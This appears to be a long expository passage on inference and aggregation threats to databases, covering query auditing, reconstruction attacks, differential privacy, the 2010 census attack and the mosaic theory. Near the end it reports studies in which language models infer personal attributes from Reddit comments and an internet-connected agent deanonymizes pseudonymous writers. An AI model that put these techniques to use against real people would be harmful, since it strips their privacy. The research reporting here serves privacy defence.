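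These results also use a weak standard of privacy, which counts a disclosure only when the user can determine a value exactly. In the computer science department, a user could work out from the three permitted totals that Dodd earns 12 more than Lord, and that Lord and Irons together earn 6. If no salary is negative, Lord earns at most 6, so Dodd earns between 12 and 18, but the equations test does not count this as a disclosure.

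A stricter standard limits how much the answers may change the user's beliefs. For any range that a salary might plausibly fall in, the auditor compares the user's probability for that range before and after the queries. The ratio of the two must stay between 1/(1 + λ) and 1 + λ, where the administrator chooses λ. With λ = 0.5, if the user initially sees a 20 per cent chance that Dodd earns between 14 and 16, that probability must stay between 13.3 and 30 per cent after the answers.

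To apply this standard without looking at the true answer, the auditor generates many random datasets that fit the past answers. It calculates the new answer for each one, and refuses the query if too many of these answers would shift some probability too far. The method is simulatable, and with suitable settings it keeps the chance of a breach over a fixed number of queries below a chosen limit. But generating the datasets may take too long for a large database.

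*An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, by Lu, Li and colleagues, reduced the computation needed for a simpler standard, in which the auditor tracks the highest and lowest value that each person's record could have. Earlier methods recalculated these bounds from the entire history at every query. The new method stores the current bounds in a compact form and updates them.

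### What an auditor must assume

Every history-based auditor described so far requires a decision about whose queries to track together. As with an overlap limit, two users, or one user with two accounts, can split an attack between them if their histories are separate, but a shared history means that honest users are refused some answers because of other people's queries. Nabar and colleagues' survey described collusion as largely unaddressed in systems that answer queries interactively.

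Collusion doesn't matter under one definition of privacy. Perfect privacy requires that the answers leave the probability of every possible version of the secret unchanged. If each possible record is in the database or absent independently of the others, a set of queries can break this rule only if one of the queries breaks it alone. The auditor can then check each query separately, without keeping a history. But the rule is so strict that, if employees' phone numbers are secret, the auditor must refuse even to list their names, because the list reveals how many employees there are and so gives some information about the set of phone numbers.

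Auditing also depends on assumptions about what users already know. Lord, for example, can combine his own salary of 3 with the three totals that the auditor approved as safe and work out that Irons earns 3, Dodd 15 and Adams 20. If the auditor can identify Lord as the user, it can add his salary to the equations, but it can't add what a colleague told him.

The standard based on probabilities has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the auditor and the user start with the same beliefs. Nabar and colleagues' survey gives the example of a user who believes that all men are less than a foot tall. Any truthful answer about average height would change that user's beliefs enormously, so an auditor that allowed for such a user could release nothing.

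An answer can complete an inference about someone even if it reveals nothing about any individual record. In Dwork's example, someone knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database gives average heights for different groups, they can look up the average for Lithuanian women and calculate Turing's height. He doesn't have to be in the database, so an auditor could examine every record in it and find no reason to refuse the query.

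## Can noise and a cumulative limit bound total disclosure?

An auditor has to refuse some queries because it answers the others exactly. A database can instead add random noise to its answers. In the tracker attack on Dodd, the user subtracted a count of four from a count of five. If each count could be wrong by two or three, a difference of one would reveal very little. But if the user keeps asking, the errors tend to cancel out over many answers. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors must be to protect the data despite this.

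### Rebuilding a database from inexact answers

In their model, a database holds one secret bit, 0 or 1, for each of n people. A user can choose any group of them and ask how many have a 1. Each answer may be off by at most E.

Suppose the bit records whether each of the twelve people at the university belongs to a trade union, and E is 1. There are 4,096 possible groups (2^12) and 4,096 possible membership lists. The attacker asks how many members each group contains, then discards any list that disagrees with any answer by more than 1. The true list always survives. A list that wrongly includes Baker, Engel and Grady implies a count of 3 for that group. The true count is 0, so the database can answer at most 1, and the attacker discards the list. A surviving list can therefore include at most two people who aren't members and, by the same reasoning, leave out at most two who are. At least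 eight of its twelve entries are correct.

In general, a surviving list has at most 2E mistakes of each kind, or 4E in total, however large the database is. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right. To prevent this, the database must add errors proportional to n, the number of people, which would make most of its answers useless. But the attack takes 2^n queries, a 302-digit number for 1,000 people.

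Dinur and Nissim's second result is more worrying because the attack needs a number of queries that is only polynomial in n. It works when the errors are well below the square root of n. The attacker asks about random groups, tossing a coin to decide whether to include each person.

Suppose a database covers 10,000 people, its answers are wrong by at most 3, and a candidate list is wrong about 1,000 people. A random group contains about half of those 1,000. The list's mistakes in the two directions rarely cancel completely, so its count for the group typically differs from the true count by about 16 or more. Whenever the difference exceeds 6, the list's count is more than 3 away from the database's answer, and the attacker can rule the list out. The list has at most a 32 per cent chance of remaining after each query. There are 2^10,000 possible lists, but after 10,000 queries almost certainly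 none that is wrong about 1,000 or more people remains. The attacker doesn't have to try the lists one by one, because linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find values that fit the answers, which the attacker then rounds to 0 or 1.

Ullman wrote in *Reconstruction Attacks* (2017) that "releasing overly accurate answers to too many statistics is blatantly non-private." This limit applies to every way of protecting the answers, with or without noise.

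Reconstruction attacks also work on real systems. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes an attack on Diffix, a commercial system that added two kinds of noise. One kind depended on the records in the group, so a user who reworded a question got the same error and couldn't average it away. The other grew with the number of conditions in the query, so that specifying a random group would add a lot of noise. The attack avoided this by using a single condition to select a random-looking group.

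A database can also limit how many queries it answers. Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, observed that as databases grow, a cap well below n, the number of rows, becomes realistic. But such a cap counts every answer equally, whether it reveals a lot about someone or almost nothing.

### Differential privacy

In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a way to measure how much an answer can reveal about one person. Imagine two databases that are identical except for one person's record. A method of answering queries is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

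probability of an answer in S from one database ≤ e^ε × probability of an answer in S from the other.

A small ε means the answers would have been almost equally likely whatever the person's record contained. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose someone knows everyone's union membership except Dodd's, and thinks Dodd is as likely to be a member as not. After seeing the answer, they can be at most 52.5 per cent sure either way.

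For counts, the usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error shrinks by a factor of e^ε for each additional unit away from zero. One person's record can change a count by at most 1, so it can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. The average size of the error is 1/ε, which is 10 when ε is 0.1.

With this noise, the tracker attack gives a difference of 1 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20. That reveals almost nothing, but the user can repeat both queries and average the answers. After 1,600 repetitions of each, with fresh noise every time, the standard deviation falls to 0.5, and the difference of 1 starts to become detectable. The database therefore also needs to limit the total disclosure across queries.

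### Adding up the losses

Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss from several answers. In the simplest one, k answers with a loss of ε each have a total loss of at most kε, so a hundred answers at 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 10. The losses add because the probability of a series of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. If one person's record can change each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, it can change the product by a factor of at most e^(kε). This holds even if the user chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

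*Advanced Composition* (Smith, 2025) explains that nobody can prove a better general bound under the strict definition. A slightly weaker definition adds a small number δ (delta), roughly the probability that the loss exceeds ε, to the right-hand side of the inequality. Under this definition, the total grows only with the square root of k when ε is small, because some answers point towards the truth about a person and others away from it, so their effects partly cancel.

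*The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) credits this advanced composition theorem to Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan. If each answer satisfies the strict definition, the total loss is at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε - 1).

For 100 answers at 0.1 each and a failure probability of one in a million, the first term is 0.1 × √(200 × 13.8), or about 5.26. The second is 10 × 0.105, or 1.05. The total is about 6.3, compared with 10 from simple addition. At the same 0.1 per answer and the same failure probability, simple addition gives the lower bound for up to 34 answers, and the designer can use whichever bound is lower.

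A total of 6.3 is still a weak guarantee. Since e^6.3 is more than 500, someone who was 50 per cent sure of a guess could end up 99.8 per cent sure. To keep the total at 1 for the same 100 answers, the database has to reduce ε to about 0.018 per answer, which raises the average error in each count from 10 to about 54. Under simple addition, the average error would be 100.

A privacy budget caps the total privacy loss over all answers about a dataset. If the budget is 10 and the losses are simply added, the user attacking Dodd can ask each of the two queries 50 times before the database stops answering. The difference between the two averages still has a standard deviation of 2.8, which is too large to show whether one extra person is in the group.

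Noise and a cumulative limit can bound the total disclosure from combined answers, at least for statistics. The noise limits the privacy loss from each answer, even when it is combined with others, and the database keeps a running total of these losses to enforce the limit. Unlike an auditor, it needs to store only that total. Its refusals reveal nothing about the records if they depend only on the total and on the loss set for the next answer. The theorem also covers combinations the designer didn't anticipate, including those with facts the user learned elsewhere. Dwork, in *Differential privacy*, called the ability to measure cumulative loss the key to the method's success.

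Someone still has to decide how to divide the budget. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares it to money that a designer allocates among the parts of a system. Giving one part more makes its answers more accurate but leaves less for the others, so the designer has to judge which parts matter most.

### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau has tested a reconstruction attack on its own published tables. In 2010 it counted 308.7 million people and published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, which may have only one resident. Before making the tables, it swapped some households' records with those of households elsewhere. It kept the swapped file confidential. It released only a 10 per cent sample of individual records, applied further protections to them, and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. These rules were based on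 the assumption that tables reveal less than records do.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested the assumption. They took 34 of the 180 sets of tables, containing about 5 billion independent statistics, and tried to recover everyone's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, this takes no computing. One table shows a single resident, who is white. Another shows that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he isn't Hispanic. For larger blocks, the team wrote each statistic as an equation and used commercial software to find records that satisfied all of them.

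Many sets of records might fit the same tables, so the team also calculated how much any two solutions could differ. In 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution exists if ages are grouped into 38 bands. An attacker can establish this from the published tables alone. When the team left out two of the 34 sets of tables, they could be certain about only 83 million people, so adding those two sets, neither of which lists any individual, determined the records of another 14 million.

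The reconstructed records have no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to databases that the Bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011. This gave them a race and ethnicity for 166 million named people. They checked these matches against the original census responses and confirmed 68 million, or 41 per cent. To simulate an attacker with better data, they repeated the matching with names, ages and addresses from the census itself, and confirmed 78 per cent of the matches.

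### Could guessing do as well?

Critics argued that chance explained most of the Bureau's success. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, examined an earlier version of the experiment, in which 46.5 per cent of the reconstructed records matched someone on the same block by exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. They simulated 10,000 blocks and found that a random age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6 per cent of the time. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each block would be right 77.8 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two gives 40.9 per cent, not far below the Bureau's figure. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made a similar argument using actual 2010 census data.

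Abowd and colleagues objected that the simulation counted a guess as correct if anyone on the block fitted it, so many guesses could match the same person, whereas their own method used each record only once. But they accepted that guessing does about as well as reconstruction for the country as a whole. When they assigned everyone in the commercial data the most common race and ethnicity on their block, they confirmed 45.9 per cent of matches, compared with 41.2 per cent for the reconstruction.

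Abowd and colleagues replied that the national figure measures the wrong thing. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 per cent of residents identified as white in 2020, so anyone can guess a resident's race with confidence, even if that resident never returned a census form. They count an inference as a breach only if an attacker could not have made it without the person's own response in the tables. They therefore looked at people who differed from the most common race or ethnicity on their block, were the only person there of their sex and age band, and lived on a block with only one solution. The table gives the percentage of matches made with the commercial data that were correct.

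| Method | Everyone | People unlike their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2 | 95.4 |
| Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity | 45.9 | 3.3 |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9 | 20.9 |

The census responses include 3.4 million such people. With the better data, the attack matched 2.4 million of them, 2.3 million correctly. Guessing almost always fails for this group, so the objection about chance does not apply to them. But they are only about 1 per cent of the population, and the critics were right that the national match rates had not demonstrated a breach.

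The two sides also disagree about whether anyone would bother to attack the tables. Ruggles and Van Riper argued that the census asks for little sensitive information, and that much of what it asks for is available from sources such as voter registers. Abowd and colleagues, who all worked for the Bureau as employees or contractors during the research, replied that a similar attack using other tables might reveal that a child is adopted or that a household has more occupants than its lease allows. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) objected that nobody has documented anyone being reidentified from the published tables.

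For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with differentially private noise. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 responses, only 22 per cent of the attack's matches for people unlike their neighbours were correct, about the same as guessing in proportion to the block's mix. Swapping half of all homes would have left 76 per cent correct.

### The 2026 ban on noise

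Abowd and colleagues published the final version of their study in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in summer 2025. A year later, the Department of Commerce prohibited the Bureau from using noise, the method Abowd and colleagues had defended, in any statistical product. The department's order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect on 4 June. It requires the Bureau to prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or grouping ages. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) criticised the department for issuing the order without public comment.

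The department says its priority is accuracy. According to The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026), Bureau officials said they saw the order as an attempt to maintain public trust, because noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) also classifies swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method.

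The order doesn't affect data already published, including the 2020 census. The Bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027, and to finish changing the methods of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, by 2029. Quinterno (2026), North Carolina's census liaison, reported in September that the Bureau had indefinitely delayed the survey's one-year results for 2025. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), data expert Beth Jarosz warned that neighbourhood figures were at risk and that the Bureau might be unable to publish data for rural communities.

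Coarser tables give an attacker fewer equations, but the totals for broad groups are still exact, so an attacker can still subtract one from another. Rounding to the nearest ten introduces an error of at most 5, and Dinur and Nissim's attacks require only an upper limit on the error. Neither coarsening nor rounding comes with a theorem that gives the total disclosure from all the tables together.

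Withholding figures has a similar weakness. If a table omits one number but gives the total and all the others, anyone can calculate the missing one, so the Bureau has to withhold more numbers to protect it. Abowd and colleagues found that the 1980 census rules, which lack this second step, would have removed up to 87.7 per cent of the block-level tables used for redrawing voting districts and still given no provable protection against reconstruction. In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen argued that the new order moves the Bureau back towards those rules.

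### What a budget leaves unprotected

The main drawback of differential privacy is that it makes answers less accurate, especially for small groups. An average error of 10 hardly matters for a count of 5 million, but it makes a count of 5 meaningless. Dinur and Nissim's results imply that no other method can give accurate answers to unlimited queries and still protect the records. Some of the error is avoidable, though. Dwork pointed out that if the accounting overestimates the privacy loss, answers are less accurate than they need to be.

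Once users have used up the budget for a set of records, the database must refuse every further query about them, however important. If the administrator grants a new budget each year, the total loss keeps growing. If each user has a separate budget, users can pool their answers, as they can when each user has a separate audit history.

The Bureau avoided running out of its privacy budget in 2020 by using it in advance. It built a protected file of records from noisy statistics, then made its main population tables from that file. Calculations on already protected output add no privacy loss, so anyone can query the file without limit. However, the answers may be poor for questions the designers didn't plan for.

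A budget limits disclosure only from the organisation that enforces it. Suppose a hospital and an insurer both hold records on the same patient, and each limits its total loss to 1. Someone who uses both sources may learn as much as a loss of 2 allows, and neither organisation will know. With ten organisations, the bound is 10. The composition theorem still gives the correct total, but nobody is tracking it. If one of the organisations publishes exact statistics, there may be no useful bound.

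Differential privacy protects each individual's contribution to the data, but people can still learn facts about groups or the world. In Dwork's example, a noisy average would still be enough to estimate Turing's height. The guarantee also weakens as it is extended to larger groups. If four housemates' records all reflect the same secret, a privacy loss of 0.1 for one person becomes up to 0.4 for the secret they share.

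This makes the method a poor fit for many of the military examples in which the aggregation problem first arose. An army that wants to hide its fighting strength could release the number of its combat units with an average error of 10. The noise would hide whether any particular unit exists, but if there are several hundred units, an enemy would still learn roughly how strong the army is.

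## Can data be labelled so that no permitted combination reveals a secret?

Adding noise works for researchers who want statistics, but not for users who need exact answers, such as a technician who has to know which circuit is down. Databases for users who need exact answers usually protect individual items with labels. In these multilevel databases, users see only the items at or below their clearance, and the system checks each access separately. If a designer could choose the labels so that the items visible at one level never revealed anything above it, the system wouldn't have to keep track of what each user had read.

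Ashby and colleagues used the Acme Technology Company, the imaginary firm whose research fields an outsider might guess from its employees' degrees, to work through the difficulties. Acme does research for companies and government agencies. Its database covers employees, their education, projects, clients and the critical technologies that some projects use. In a simplified version with two labels, low and high, a low user may see every project and every client. The link between each project and the client that sponsors it is high, so the designer stores it in a separate high table. The identities of the critical technologies are also high.

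Labels can leak secrets even when nobody reads a high item. Suppose a high project is called Kestrel, and a low employee tries to register a new project under that name. If the database rejects the duplicate, the employee learns that a hidden Kestrel exists. Dorothy Denning and others proposed accepting the new record and treating each record's label as part of its name, so that a low Kestrel and a high Kestrel can coexist. This technique, called polyinstantiation, prevents the leak but leaves the database with two records that may conflict. A workshop summary in the volume that Burns edited describes an Air Force airlift system that handles such conflicts by showing high users only the high record.

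### Three kinds of inference channel

All three types of inference channel that Garvey, Lunt and Stickel distinguished can occur at Acme.

Suppose the designer hides one path between projects and clients, but the project table still gives each project's contract number, and the client table lists the contracts each client has signed. This leaves a logical, or deductive, channel: a low user can find a project's sponsor by looking up its contract number in the client table.

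Now suppose the client table has no contract numbers, but the project table names the town where Acme tests each project's equipment. A low user who knows that the equipment is for ships and that only one of Acme's clients has a shipyard in that town can again name the sponsor. This is an abductive channel, because the inference depends on knowing about the shipyard, which isn't in the database.

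An inference channel can also be probabilistic. Suppose a project uses one of ten critical technologies, all equally likely, and the degrees of the people working on it rule out eight. The chance that a user with low clearance guesses the technology correctly rises from 10 to 50 per cent. If Acme considers anything above 25 per cent too risky, it needs to close the channel.

Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed measuring a partial leak by the share of the user's uncertainty that the low data remove. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Ten equally likely technologies give log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of uncertainty, and two give 1 bit. By narrowing ten technologies to two, the degrees therefore remove (3.32 - 1)/3.32, or 70 per cent, of the uncertainty. But a designer can rarely calculate how uncertain a user is, and the measure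 doesn't account for the effort needed to infer the secret. It counts an encrypted message as almost completely revealed, because someone could in principle try every key.

Garvey, Lunt and Stickel suggested using a theorem-proving program to search for ways of deriving each high fact from low data, with an effort score for every step and for every outside fact the user would have to know. If even the easiest derivation takes enough effort, a designer can argue that the secret is reasonably safe.

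### Closing channels in the design

Designers who find a channel usually raise the label of something on it. Acme could label contract numbers high. SRI International built a program called DISSECT that looks for tables connected by both a high path and a low one, and can suggest which labels to raise. A person still has to judge whether the two paths mean the same thing, because a low path between projects and clients might show only who once bid for the work.

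Other channels come from regularities in the data. *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su and Ozsoyoglu, 1991) examines functional dependencies, in which one or more items determine another. In its first example, everyone of the same rank in a company earns the same salary. Ranks are secret and salaries are top secret. An employee with a secret clearance who knows their own salary can work out what every colleague of the same rank earns. The company can prevent this by making ranks top secret as well.

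If several items together determine a secret, Su and Ozsoyoglu required the designer to raise the label of only one, because a user who lacks one item cannot be certain of the secret. This is a weak standard. Suppose a student's average grade is secret and the 20 equally weighted grades behind it are not. Hiding one grade satisfies the rule, but if grades run from 0 to 4, a user who sees the other 19 can still narrow the average to a range of 0.2.

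Raising one label can also make it necessary to raise another. Suppose that Acme's salaries are high, low users can see everything else about employees, and three dependencies hold:

- Grade determines salary.
- Job title and office together determine grade.
- Job title and start date together determine grade.

Acme has to label grades high, because grade alone determines salary. But low users can still work out a grade, and so a salary, from the title and either the office or the start date. Suppose Acme estimates the loss to low users from hiding each item as 3 for the office, 5 for the start date and 7 for the title. Hiding the title is the worse choice for blocking either inference alone, but it blocks both for a loss of 7, whereas hiding the office and the start date means a loss of 8.

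Su and Ozsoyoglu proved that finding the smallest set of labels to raise is NP-complete. As with auditing yes/no data, a method that is fast in every case exists only if P = NP. Their proof starts from the hitting set problem, which was already known to be NP-complete. That problem is to find the smallest set of items that includes at least one from each of several groups.

Ashby and colleagues' survey contains a small example by the database researcher T. Y. Lin, in which the sensitive collections are ABC, ACF, DFYZ and EFGH. Hiding F breaks up the last three, and hiding A, B or C breaks up the first, so hiding two items is enough. Su and Ozsoyoglu turned any problem of this kind into a labelling problem by treating each collection as the items that determine one secret. The solution that raises the fewest items' labels then identifies the smallest set of items to hide.

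They still recommended an exact method, because they expected most databases to have few dependencies. The method tries combinations of labels and abandons any that is already worse than the best one found. If there are 20 dependencies, each with three items whose labels could be raised, there are about 3.5 billion combinations (3^20).

The theorem still allows Acme to close every known channel quickly by labelling everything high. Finding the least secrecy that works may take too long, so designers tend to hide more than they need to. Chen (2005), in *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*, reported that design-time methods often over-classify data. Some labels also can't be raised, because the information is already public or the law requires its publication.

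### Controlling inference at run time

A run-time controller leaves the labels low and tries to stop each user from completing an inference channel. Acme could let a low user see either a project's contract number or the clients' lists of contracts, but not both. Someone who only needs to check an invoice could still do so.

The research organisation MITRE built a controller of this kind on top of a commercial database. It modified queries based on security rules, the records users had already fetched, and some facts from outside the database. Another project, LOCK Data Views, recorded which files the system had used to answer queries from users with low clearance. Once those users had seen enough to complete a secret, the system could raise the label of the next answer or of the file itself.

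Such a controller can keep more data available than fixed labels can, but Chen noted that checking the actual data during queries takes a lot of computation. Ashby and colleagues added that someone has to decide how long to keep the histories. Users can also pool what they have read, as they can with query auditing.

The controller's decisions may also reveal its rules, much as an auditor's refusals can reveal data. Lunt's summary of the discussions in Burns's volume gives the example of a rule that all flights to Baghdad are top secret. Users with low clearance who notice which entries the database rejects or removes from view could infer the rule, which may itself be sensitive.

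Some leaks need only one query, and a system can stop them without a history of past queries. Sushil Jajodia described a database with an open table of employees and their projects and a secret table of projects and their types. A user with low clearance asks for the names of employees whose projects appear in the secret table. The answer contains only open names, but it reveals whose projects are in the secret table. The system can prevent this by computing the answer only from data the user may see.

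### Rules about quantity

Labels work poorly for cardinal aggregation, where a collection is sensitive because of its size. No entry in an intelligence agency's telephone book is more revealing than the others, so there is no obvious one to hide.

Ashby and colleagues considered splitting 1,000 items into ten blocks of 100, where more than 300 items together are sensitive. If each user can see only three blocks, no user can exceed the limit alone. But a user who needs an item from a fourth block can't get it, and two users with no blocks in common have 600 items between them. Alternatively, the agency can classify the whole telephone book as high and release single numbers on request, as a telephone operator does. The operator can ask why the caller wants a number, but this is impractical when there are many requests.

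Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, argued that designers should name the specific secrets in a database and limit how much of each one users can see. According to Ashby and colleagues, the method counts the different records each user has seen, so rereading a record doesn't use up more of the limit. It also counts records requested under a different description. For example, if the list of people in Building 1 is sensitive and everyone in Division A works there, a query about Division A counts towards the limit. The method worked only for single-table databases and simple conditions.

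Even a correct count doesn't show that the limit makes sense. Catherine Meadows considers such rules unsound, with good reason. A label normally reflects the harm that disclosing an item would do. Each telephone book entry's label implies that disclosing it does no harm, yet the agency treats all the entries together as secret. If the secret is the size of the agency, an outsider might estimate it by counting cars in the car park, which the rule doesn't prevent. The rule would also classify a list of the agency's cleaners, even if it revealed nothing important.

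The objection is weaker when the organisation can say what the collection reveals. Victoria Ashby found a military classification guide that left individual cargo movements unclassified but classified the plan behind them. Someone who sees enough movements may be able to reconstruct the plan. The plan is therefore a definite secret to protect, and a designer can at least ask how many movements would reveal it.

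Agencies keep rules about quantity for practical reasons. Ashby and colleagues traced most of these rules to a conflict between protecting information and working efficiently with outside organisations, whose staff may have no clearance. Such a rule lets an agency give a supplier the purchasing office's phone number while still forbidding anyone to publish the whole phone book, even if no database can enforce the rule reliably.

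### Compilations and the mosaic theory in US law

US classification policy partly meets the critics' objection. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That association must qualify for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. A rule that any set of more than five records is secret doesn't pass this test on the number alone, because an official has to identify something that the records reveal together.

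In court, the government often makes a broader argument, called the mosaic theory, that pieces of information with little value separately can become significant in combination. The most familiar disputes arise under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see federal records, with exceptions for matters such as national security. The government cites the theory to justify withholding documents that look harmless. Just Security, a website on national security law, reported that the government has done this increasingly often since the September 2001 attacks.

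The case for the theory is that a foreign intelligence service may hold information that makes a trivial detail useful, and a judge is badly placed to know which details are useful. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted that such a detail "may appear of great moment to one who has a broad view". emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* notes that a federal appeals court later repeated the passage. The FBI had looked into the problem by 1982. According to Judge Williams in an appeals opinion, the bureau's director published an article that year about a test called Operation Mosaic, which concerned seemingly innocuous information released under the Act.

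David Pozen examined the mosaic theory in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* note, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. He accepted that the theory is essentially valid, but argued that agencies had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable, conflicted with the Act, and invited abuse. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) likewise treats the theory as uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but notes that the government usually offers it as an argument.

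Pozen's criticism is convincing. If an agency says that an unnamed adversary might combine a document with other, unnamed documents, the person who requested it has nothing to rebut, and the agency could say the same of almost any document. The test for compilations is stricter because it requires officials to identify what the combination reveals. A court could ask the agency to do the same in private.

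Defendants have used the same reasoning against the government. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *United States v. Maynard* that the police had conducted a search by tracking a man's car for four weeks, even though anyone could have watched each journey. When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones*, opinions by Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of this approach, which, according to Just Security, took account of how long the monitoring lasted and how much it revealed.

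### What users already know

Both labelling and the mosaic theory depend on what someone else already knows. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed how ordinary that knowledge can be in *k-Anonymity* (2002). She described medical records that a Massachusetts agency had collected on about 135,000 state employees and their families. The agency believed the data were anonymous and gave copies to researchers and industry. The records had no names but included each patient's birth date, sex and postal code.

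Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter register for 20 dollars. It listed each voter's name and address, along with the same three details as the medical records: birth date, sex and postal code. William Weld, then the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the register had his birth date. Three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his postal code, so Sweeney could pick out his medical records.

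The secret was the link between a name and a diagnosis, and neither file contained it. The agency could have removed the birth dates, but it would have had to anticipate that someone would match its file with the voter register. Using figures from the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that these three details were probably enough to single out 87 per cent of the US population. In 2006, Philippe Golle recalculated the figure as about 63 per cent for the 2000 census.

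Sweeney's proposed remedy was to make the details less precise until each person in the released data shared the same combination of them with at least k − 1 others. With k = 5, the agency might replace birth dates with birth years and merge neighbouring postal codes. But someone still has to decide which details an outsider could look up. If the agency overlooks one, such as the date of a hospital visit that a newspaper reported, that detail may single out a patient in a group of five. Data that other people publish after the release can also make a safe set of labels unsafe, even if the database doesn't change.

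### Inference from ordinary text

Sweeney needed two tables with matching columns, but language models can find similar clues in ordinary writing. The test data in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) include the remark "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here", which points to Tokyo. In another example, someone who lives in Istanbul misses Sunday breakfasts with their parents in Ankara. The paper lists the writer's home, birthplace, age and level of education as things a reader could infer from this second example.

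*SPARC* (2026), a study of what speech reveals about the speaker, describes the main experiment on real text, published by Robin Staab and colleagues in 2024. They gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal attributes, such as age and location. The models did not need to have memorised the comments during training. The researchers reported that the best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time.

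People can reduce this risk by changing their text. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) tested a defence that reduced the accuracy of open-source models to below 5 per cent on a new collection of real Reddit posts. Only part of the defence works against closed-source models, but that part still reduced their accuracy substantially. The defence can't protect posts that someone else has already copied.

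Models can also identify the writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent access to the internet and to text by people who had not used their real names. Some used the technology forum Hacker News, and others had taken part in interviews conducted by Anthropic's AI interviewer. The agent identified people with high precision, doing work that would take a dedicated human investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of tracing people who write under pseudonyms no longer protects them.

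This weakens the case for leaving inference channels open when they take a lot of work to exploit. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel expected a long chain of reasoning to give some protection, because the user would have to do more work. A designer who relies on that protection today has to estimate how much work the reasoning would take for a program, which can repeat it for thousands of people.

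## What must a check remember to enforce a rule about combinations?

Even when a designer knows which combination of accesses reveals a secret, the system needs a check that can block it. Suppose a policy lets an employee read either the list of names or the list of salaries, but not both. A check that keeps no record of past accesses can't distinguish a newcomer from someone who has just read the names. If it lets newcomers read either list, it will also let someone who has read the names read the salaries. It can prevent employees from reading both only by refusing one list to everyone, including people who would never have asked for the other.

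The same reasoning applies to any two accesses that are harmless alone and forbidden together. In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) ranked monitors by how much they record about the past. Per-access checks, which he called memoryless, rank lowest.

### One bit of memory

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes monitors with memory as security automata. At any moment an automaton is in one of several states, and the state is its only record of the past. Before the program takes a step, the monitor checks whether the current state allows it. If so, the program continues and the automaton may change state; otherwise, the monitor halts the program. Schneider's first example is a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file.

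| Current state | Program tries to read a file | Program tries to send a message |
|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and change to "file read" | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Halt the program |

The monitor needs only one bit of memory because it has two states. In the finance office, the agent could answer suppliers until it opened the payroll file. After that, it could still write the monthly summary, but the monitor would stop it from sending salaries to a supplier. A check that judged each access separately had to block either the summary or the correspondence with suppliers.

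But this rule is stricter than the office's policy. After opening the payroll file, the agent can't even send a supplier an invoice number. Schneider pointed out that a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule in place of the intended one, but doing so also stops some harmless behaviour. In the extreme case, the stricter rule forbids everything.

One bit is enough here because only one order is dangerous. Reading both the names and the salaries is dangerous in either order, so that automaton needs three states: neither list read, names read, and salaries read. In general, a monitor has to distinguish two histories if some later series of accesses is permitted after one and forbidden after the other.

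To enforce the army rule that classified more than five records together, while letting users reread records, a monitor must store exactly which records each user has seen. A table of 1,000 records has about 8.3 trillion possible sets of up to five records, so the monitor needs 43 bits per user, which fit in six bytes.

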